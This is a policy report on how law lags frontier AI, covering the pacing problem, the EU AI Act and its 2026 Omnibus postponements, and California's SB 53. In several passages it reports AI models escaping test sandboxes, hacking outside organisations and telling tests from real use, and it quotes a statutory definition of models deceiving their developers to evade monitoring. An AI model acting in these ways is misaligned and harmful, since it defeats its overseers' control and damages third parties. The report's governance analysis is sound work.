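# Law, Liability and Planning for Rapidly Improving AI, 2025–2035

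## Why law can fall behind a technology

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Developers release stronger ones every few months, while legislatures usually take years to write a law and bring it into force. In April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws. No US federal statute required developers to test such a model before release. In June, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models using export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from going abroad. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the company had to suspend access, and the restriction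 ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, adds that the gap is widening. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, contrast AI systems, which improve significantly from month to month, with major laws, which typically take years. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, traces the complaint from the railways, whose legal problems had already filled two treatises by 1858, through in vitro fertilisation to the Internet. Bennett Moses also distrusts the usual picture of a race between law and technology, because it treats each as a single thing with a measurable position on a track. Many inventions, such as the electric can opener, need no new law.

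### Where the time goes

Regulatory lag is the time between when a capability or harm appears and when a binding rule applies to it. Somebody has to notice the problem, draft a rule, get it adopted and apply it. Whether the rule then has any effect depends on enforcement. Each stage has its own causes of delay.

Lawmakers are slow to notice problems because developers hold most of the evidence and the tests are weak. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model performs in use, and report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. Companies also keep their training data and many internal results private, so outsiders fall back on counting incidents. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, reports that Stanford University's AI Index found 362 incident reports for 2025 in two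 major databases, against 233 for 2024. That 55 per cent rise could mean more harm, more use or more reporting, and legislators cannot tell which from the count.

Rules take a long time to draft when the technology they cover keeps changing. Some current rules use a compute threshold, which means they are triggered when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by using more computation while the model works on an answer, which a count of training operations does not include. Similarly, the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. Looser wording does not solve the problem. Bennett Moses argues that drafters cannot make a statute fit technologies that do not yet exist without weakening at least some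 kinds of law, and would rather rely on courts, agencies and law reform bodies to keep the legal system as a whole up to date.

Even when a bill is drafted quickly, its adoption depends on votes. On the day of Anthropic's warning about Mythos, two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, drafted a bipartisan bill to require safety tests of AI models. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the bill had not moved five months later, and that the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee thought a vote on any AI legislation unlikely before 2027. Governments fear falling behind in a race that could shape economic and military power, and many countries are waiting for the United States and China to set the tone.

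Even after a legislature passes a law, companies need time to comply, and officials have to set up the bodies and write the standards the law relies on. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 but didn't appoint the Act's 60-member scientific panel on frontier models until June 2026. It has also delayed some of the key rules for high-risk uses.

Enforcement needs legal powers, staff and money. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, and Parekh puts the Commission's AI safety unit at about 40 people. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before release, so OpenAI's breach of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face that summer fell into a grey area. In the United States, Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, compares the federal AI testing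 centre's budget of about $10 million a year with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. The comparison is rough because the drug regulator can keep a product off the market, whereas the testing centre runs a voluntary scheme, and more money alone would not change that.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

Faster procedure would shorten several of these stages, but it would not remove a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

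*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why a technology becomes harder to change over time. Its effects show only once people use it at scale and arrange their lives and businesses around it, and by then some groups have an interest in keeping it. This has already partly happened with general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so fixing a model after deployment disrupts the services built on it. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical settings needed to run it, anyone can download and run the model, and nobody can recall it.

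Thierer reads the Collingridge dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem that puts more stress on its social causes and implies that societies should control a technology while it is young. Collingridge's own remedies were broader. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that tolerate mistakes, and make decisions they could later correct. A system of many small units is easier to correct than one that depends on a few very large, specialised and expensive ones. By that standard, the concentration of AI services on a few models is a problem whatever rules apply to them.

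*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is less disabling in practice than its starkest versions imply. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they acted, but they did clean them up. Advocates of control often lost at first, then won as the harm grew and engineers showed that cleaner methods worked. The article also finds that control was easier where a technology did its damage through familiar mechanisms, such as known pollutants, or where a few competent organisations ran it under standard designs, as in civil aviation. It counts diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the hard cases, and general-purpose AI fits that description closely. Late control also works only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible.

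AI policy documents describe a version of Collingridge's dilemma, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A policymaker who acts too early may entrench a measure that does not work, while one who waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm in the meantime. Collingridge also started from ignorance about a technology's effects, but he feared that the technology itself would become entrenched.

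### Duties before harm and payment after it

Legislatures can respond to uncertainty with ex ante regulation or with liability. Ex ante regulation imposes duties before any harm occurs, such as testing a model or reporting on its risks. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. A regulator has to predict which capabilities will be dangerous and which precautions will help. A court hearing a liability claim can look at an actual injury and ask who caused it, so it avoids much of the forecasting that makes AI rules go out of date.

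Liability also has weaknesses, because the injured person must find out what went wrong and connect it to somebody's conduct. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether people harmed by AI can do this under existing liability law, because responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the company that builds an application on it, the business that deploys it and the user, and because information about how developers manage risk is not fully public. Compensation also cannot undo a catastrophe. Regulation and liability can support each other. Kornbluh proposes that courts treat a breach of a safety rule as evidence of negligence, which would give the injured person a ready-made standard of care.

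Rules also differ in whether anyone can enforce them. A court or an authority can impose a penalty for breaking a binding rule, while a voluntary commitment rests on the promise of the company that made it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how companies plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. A company can revise its framework in weeks, which is an advantage in a fast-moving field but also lets the company weaken it just as quickly. Kornbluh, who advocates binding law, treats the record of industry pledges, from the Seoul summit of 2024 to a "morally binding" White House accord in September 2026, as a failed experiment in self-regulation. A pledge does not end regulatory lag, which lasts until a binding rule applies.

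### Planning for 2025–2035

A planning horizon is the period ahead for which an organisation makes decisions that it cannot easily reverse. A parliament that passes a major act, a ministry that budgets for a new agency and a hospital that signs a software contract running from 2025 to 2035 all assume something about what AI will be able to do by the end of that period, even if nobody writes the assumption down.

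Law can fall behind a technology when legislators block its regulation for a fixed period, as Congress nearly did in 2025. That May, House Republicans put a clause into a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems for ten years from enactment. A critique published by the New York State Senate objected that the ban would have applied even if no federal standards existed. Two New York legislators, Gounardes and Bores (2025), argued in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* that nobody can declare such a technology safe and then leave it unmonitored for a decade. The proposal failed.

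Their objection also applies to a detailed and strict law with a ten-year life, which would rest on a guess about 2035 unless it included planned adaptation, meaning provisions from the start for how officials will gather new evidence and use it to revise the rule. That guess is hard to make, since the scenarios that Bengio and colleagues present extend only to 2030 and already range from stagnation to faster progress than today's.

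### Existing law, waiting and regulatory debt

Critics of the pacing problem reply that existing laws applied to AI from the start. Thierer (2025), in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, told a House subcommittee that every state already has general laws that can address harms from AI. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they would anywhere else. In testimony for another House hearing, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer cited a joint statement in which the heads of four federal enforcement agencies noted their existing authority over automated systems. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly that new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then brittle special rules that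 protect established firms. In Dickinson's view, the general tools of the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, were available all along.

Bennett Moses offers this side more qualified support. New technology, on that account, creates four kinds of legal problem:

- a need for special laws to restrict or encourage a new activity;
- uncertainty about how existing rules apply;
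- existing rules that cover too much or too little;
- rules whose original justification has disappeared.

A court can often settle uncertainty about how a law applies, and a legislature can amend a rule that is too wide or too narrow. Only the need for special laws requires writing new rules from scratch. The question for frontier AI is how many of the problems it raises need such laws.

Rinehart (2025), in *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, defends waiting in its own right, using the idea of a real option from finance. A firm that can invest now or later has a valuable option, because it may learn more in the meantime. A regulator who waits keeps the same kind of option, and loses it by making a rule too early. When Rinehart was writing, state legislatures already had 444 AI bills pending before the end of January.

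The argument for waiting is sound but incomplete. Let *V* be the expected saving from a better-informed rule, *H* the expected harm during the delay, and *K* the extra cost of imposing control later. Waiting is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than *H* + *K*. Rinehart's case concerns *V*. Collingridge's dilemma concerns *K*, which grows as people come to depend on the technology, and the evidence dilemma concerns *H*. *H* may be modest for biased advertising software, which existing law already covers, but it may not be for a model that could help attack a power grid. In the 2025 testimony, Thierer urges Congress to act promptly on preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) and to put federal bodies in charge of frontier model safety, which would also mean making new law for a technology that is still changing.

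Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that relying on old law creates problems that grow over time. In software, hasty workarounds create "technical debt", which makes each new feature harder to build. Governments similarly accumulate "regulatory debt" when they rely on laws written for other purposes and industries. They argue that the debt affecting AI began before AI, because Congress never dealt with the concentration, opacity and surveillance in the markets for data, cloud computing and search on which AI companies now build. A law covering only a few frontier developers would therefore leave much of the problem in place. They want Congress to rebuild the underlying law and create an expert agency. They also doubt a popular shortcut, an industry-run regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American securities brokers. That body works only because it is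 backed by nearly a century of federal securities law and answers to a government agency.

Nobody can measure regulatory debt, and the metaphor makes every use of an old statute look like a shortcut, even when the statute fits the problem. Rinehart points to the Justice Department's win over Meta on bias in housing advertisements, which relied on an existing law against discrimination. In June 2026, by contrast, officials imposed export controls, using a law about what may leave the country to decide whether a company could offer its newest models at all. When the restriction ended, there was still no federal rule for the next model.

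## The EU AI Act: rewritten before adoption, postponed after it

The European Union chose to write new law, the AI Act, which consists mostly of ex ante regulation and applies in all 27 member states. Legislators have made two large changes to the original plan. They added a chapter on general-purpose models before adopting the Act, and in July 2026 they postponed many of its central duties, which were due to apply a few days later.

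### From proposal to publication

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal for the Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models. When ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, the draft had no obvious place for a product without a fixed purpose. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, both had to agree on the text, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, dates the Act's publication to 12 July 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

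The three years of negotiation had a clear benefit, because they gave legislators time to add a chapter on frontier models, which the 2021 draft did not cover. However, they added it to a text built on product safety law, where duties usually begin when a company puts something on the market. That has since caused trouble over models that do damage before their release.

### Four tiers for AI systems

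The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. Eight of these bans have applied since February 2025.

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, where the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already require an outside assessment. Robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main duties for high-risk systems: technical documentation, data governance, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity, registration in an EU database,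 and a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and fewer fall on the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

Below the high-risk tier, some systems carry only transparency duties. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of image, audio, video and text generators must mark the output as AI-generated in a way that software can detect. The remaining systems, which make up most AI, have no specific duties under the tiers.

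A system's risk tier under the Act depends on its use, not on how powerful the technology is. A CV-sorting tool is high-risk whether it runs on a frontier model or on a small model built for the job. A frontier model that could sort CVs, write software and plan a cyberattack fits none of the tiers until somebody gives it a purpose, so legislators wrote separate duties for such models.

### Duties for general-purpose models

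Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave), assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

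A training-compute threshold initially determines which models fall under Article 55. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. The developer must notify the Commission but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. This flexibility matters because training compute is becoming a less reliable proxy for capability.

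These articles do not specify how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the same duties. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

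The Code is easier to revise than the Act, but it has less legal force than a harmonised standard, which is a type of EU technical standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to have met the corresponding duty unless somebody shows otherwise, whereas following the Code creates no such presumption. As of October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to start work on general-purpose models, so the Code will remain the main guide for some time.

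### How missing standards delayed the high-risk rules

For high-risk systems, the Commission relied on harmonised standards from the start. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, for example, and technical standards are supposed to explain how a company measures and proves it. The European Parliament's timeline records what happened:

- In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards organisations concerned, to write the standards by April 2025.
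- They missed that deadline.
- In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August 2025.
- They missed that one too.
- In October 2026 the first harmonised standard appeared, covering quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The others were still in development.

The Commission requested the standards 14 months before the Act's final text was published, so the committees began work on standards for an unfinished law. The Commission could hardly have waited, because the original timetable left companies 16 months between the completion of the standards and August 2026, when the duties for Annex III uses were to begin.

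The member states were late as well. Each was supposed to set up national authorities and name a single contact point by 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to a parliamentary briefing cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai in August 2026. The Commission guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) draws on, were still a draft on 19 May 2026, less than three months before the duties were due to apply.

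Companies could in principle have complied without harmonised standards, which make compliance easier to prove but are not required. But they would have had to devise their own tests and defend them to authorities that many countries had not yet set up. This would have been easier for a large developer with a legal department than for a small firm selling one recruitment tool.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

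The Commission proposed a remedy in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), records that Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved it on 29 June. The European Parliament's resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), confirms the June vote, so the adoption date of 29 May in Parliament's timeline is wrong. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for Annex III.

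The table sets out the dates before and after the amendment.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
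| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates are fixed and, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out, do not depend on whether the standards are ready. This gives companies certainty, but another delay by the standards bodies will not postpone the duties unless legislators pass another amendment. The schedule is tight. The standards bodies would have had to finish by August 2026 to give companies the 16 months of preparation they had under the original timetable.

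The sixteen-month postponement also exempts more recruitment and credit-scoring tools, because the high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that a company that has lawfully sold a single copy before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption has no end date for systems used by private employers or banks, although AI products change often enough that many will lose it through an update.

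Some of the amendments reduce the duties themselves. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now requires only measures that support its development. Legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not make a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger somebody. They moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The Commission may also lift particular duties for other products where existing safety law gives equal protection.

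Other amendments make the Act stricter. The new ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A provider breaks it by selling a system for that purpose, or by selling one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material. A user breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. The European Parliament and Council say they added the ban because "nudification" apps have spread since the Act was adopted. The ban began just over a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which is fast for EU law, and it could be included in a bill that had its own hard deadline.

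The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The office alone now oversees most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can inspect business premises, copy records, make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

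### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The Commission could not enforce the general-purpose AI duties during their first year. After holding back Mythos in spring 2026, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that officials would ensure access, if they needed it, once their powers began in August.

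The office can use those powers in steps, starting with a demand for information. If the answers are insufficient, or the Act's scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model directly. It can then require access to the model and even to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can order a company to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

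Enforcement of the Act faced its first test immediately. OpenAI had breached Hugging Face in July, and on 31 July, two days before enforcement began, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 recipients, according to an Agence Europe report that Soares cites. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, and appointed a lead scientific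 adviser to support testing.

The Commission took a harder tone in September. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a spokesperson telling providers to "get their house in order" and raising the possibility of a model recall. The Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report required by the Act on a May incident in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

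On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the report, the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient and had sent requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Soares had listed nearly the same subjects for the August requests, so it is unclear how much of this was new.

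By early December the office's known actions were still only requests and warnings, and it had announced no fine, restriction or recall. Four months is a short time to build a case that would survive in court, but Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, is dissatisfied with the enforcement so far, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The missed RubyGems report supports his view. An office with so few safety staff depends on incident reporting more than on any other duty, because without a report its staff may not know that there is anything to investigate.

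### Agents and models used only inside a company

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The Act has no separate category for them, but *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that most meet its definition of an AI system. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* explains that the Act's treatment of an agent depends on its purpose, function and provider, regardless of its architecture. An agent built on a general-purpose model is therefore subject to both the rules for the model and those for the system.

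The system rules are hard to apply to a general agent, because it can do high-risk work that its maker never advertised. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises providers to ask what deployers will use the agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. The Commission's draft guidelines go further and treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A provider can therefore avoid the high-risk tier by drafting these documents carefully. If a customer uses the agent to screen job applicants anyway, Article 25 can make that customer the legal provider, and a small employer may not know that it has taken on all of a provider's duties.

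None of these high-risk duties applies before December 2027. Until then, an agent's provider has to follow the transparency rules, comply with the bans and, if it also built the model, meet the general-purpose duties. Officials have yet to explain how duties written for a single output apply to a long chain of actions, some of which are harmless until the agent combines them.

It is harder to say whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides and calls the question open. The Article 2 exemption for work before release does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes a planned trial and is a poor fit for a model's escape. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential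 to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial products would struggle to meet the first condition.

The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Its position on RubyGems is consistent with this, since an incident during testing can breach a reporting duty only if the duty already applies then. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replies that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, and sees no consensus on how the office's powers apply to an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach over the summer's incidents.

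The Commission's reading fits Article 55 better, because a duty to reduce the risk of losing control of a model would be of little use if it began only on release. That reading is strongest where the company later sells the model. For a model that never leaves the company, the text supports it much less, and the Commission's toughest sanctions, which take a model off the market, would have no effect. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that even after a release, a provider can reply that it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit wants regulators to specify preventive measures, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problem.

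### Why the EU postponed its own rules

The European Parliament and Council present the delay as a repair. In the regulation's preamble they blame late standards and late national authorities, and conclude that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs without justification. They are right about the lateness, since no harmonised standard existed on that date and many countries had not named a contact point. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). But the EU institutions were partly responsible for the failure, and the delay harms people who had no part in it, such as a job applicant whom an untested tool rejects in 2027.

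Missing standards explain the new dates but not the other concessions. Legislators also weakened the duty to train staff, which did not depend on standards, citing the burden on smaller firms. This lends some support to the view that the EU gave way to industry. The New York Times investigation that Uuk summarises found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. That is evidence that governments worried about economic rivals, not that companies dictated amendments, though both can lead to the same text. The new ban and the AI Office's inspection powers also do not fit a simple account of retreat. Nor does the decision to leave the duties for frontier models unchanged, which meant that the largest AI developers gained little from the Omnibus on that point.

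Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite objection in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), arguing that the Act overregulates and imposes excessive requirements on high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus gave Brussels more time while making changes "more cosmetic than real". The amendments are more than cosmetic for machinery makers, who are no longer subject to the main regime. For the Annex III uses, the description is largely right, because providers will face almost the same requirements in December 2027 as they would have in August 2026.

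One can accept the point about time without sharing Raposo's view that the requirements are too strict. The repair argument best explains the postponement, and concern about competitiveness best explains the lighter duties that came with it. Neither change removed the cause of the delay, which is that the high-risk rules depend in practice on technical committees that legislators do not control and that have already missed two deadlines. Under the Omnibus, the Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time", but there is no alternative date if it fails.

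## California's frontier AI law and its successors in New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026, lets each developer write its own safety rules and then makes those rules legally binding on the developer. This avoided the problem in the EU, where the high-risk rules stalled because technical committees had not written the standards behind them. New York and Illinois have copied most of California's law. In summer 2026, AI agents escaped their developer's control and broke into another company, and California officials concluded that the developer had no duty to report the incident.

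### From a vetoed bill to an expert report

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. According to Mission Local, SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to maintain a kill switch, pay for an outside audit every year and assess whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, adds that the bill would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for people who cannot afford their own. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", and OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill.

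Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in late September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). SB 53, which he later signed, also covers only the largest models.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group's June 2025 report named transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as the near-term priorities. The experts did not want legislators to wait for observed harm, and also counted modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence.

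Wiener built SB 53 around those priorities, and legislators narrowed it as it advanced. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft that would have set the threshold for a large company at $100 million in annual revenue and required outside audits from 2030. The final law raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped the audits. CalCompute remained only as a plan that depends on state funding. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

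### Who and what SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model by a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

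A start-up with a very capable model and few customers therefore need only publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Even these duties may be hard to enforce, because the section on civil penalties names only large developers. The legislature acknowledged this gap, writing in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

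SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
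- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The law does not cover discrimination, small-scale fraud or harm to a single user.

### What developers must publish

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The statute sets no minimum standard for any of these, so a company can choose lenient thresholds and still comply, but it violates the statute if it breaks a commitment it has published. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30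 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release each new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details if they explain why.

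The law requires this report only when a company releases a model. For internal use, large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

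- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

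The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's register, Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

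The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety teams who notices something alarming must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

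SB 53's own protection for employees also covers disclosures to only a short list of people. The list does not include private evaluators, even though they do much of the outside checking of frontier models. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees over what *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes as alleged sharing of confidential information with independent safety evaluators. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information.

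Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. A large developer is defined as one with annual revenue of more than $500 million, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue for a year. The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models, by contrast, can rise with a company's turnover.

### How "trust but verify" is supposed to work

The working group called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those safeguards. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. Legislators can use the resulting information to write better rules later, which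 is meant to ease the evidence dilemma. SB 53 thus postpones detailed rules while requiring companies to produce the information that would justify them.

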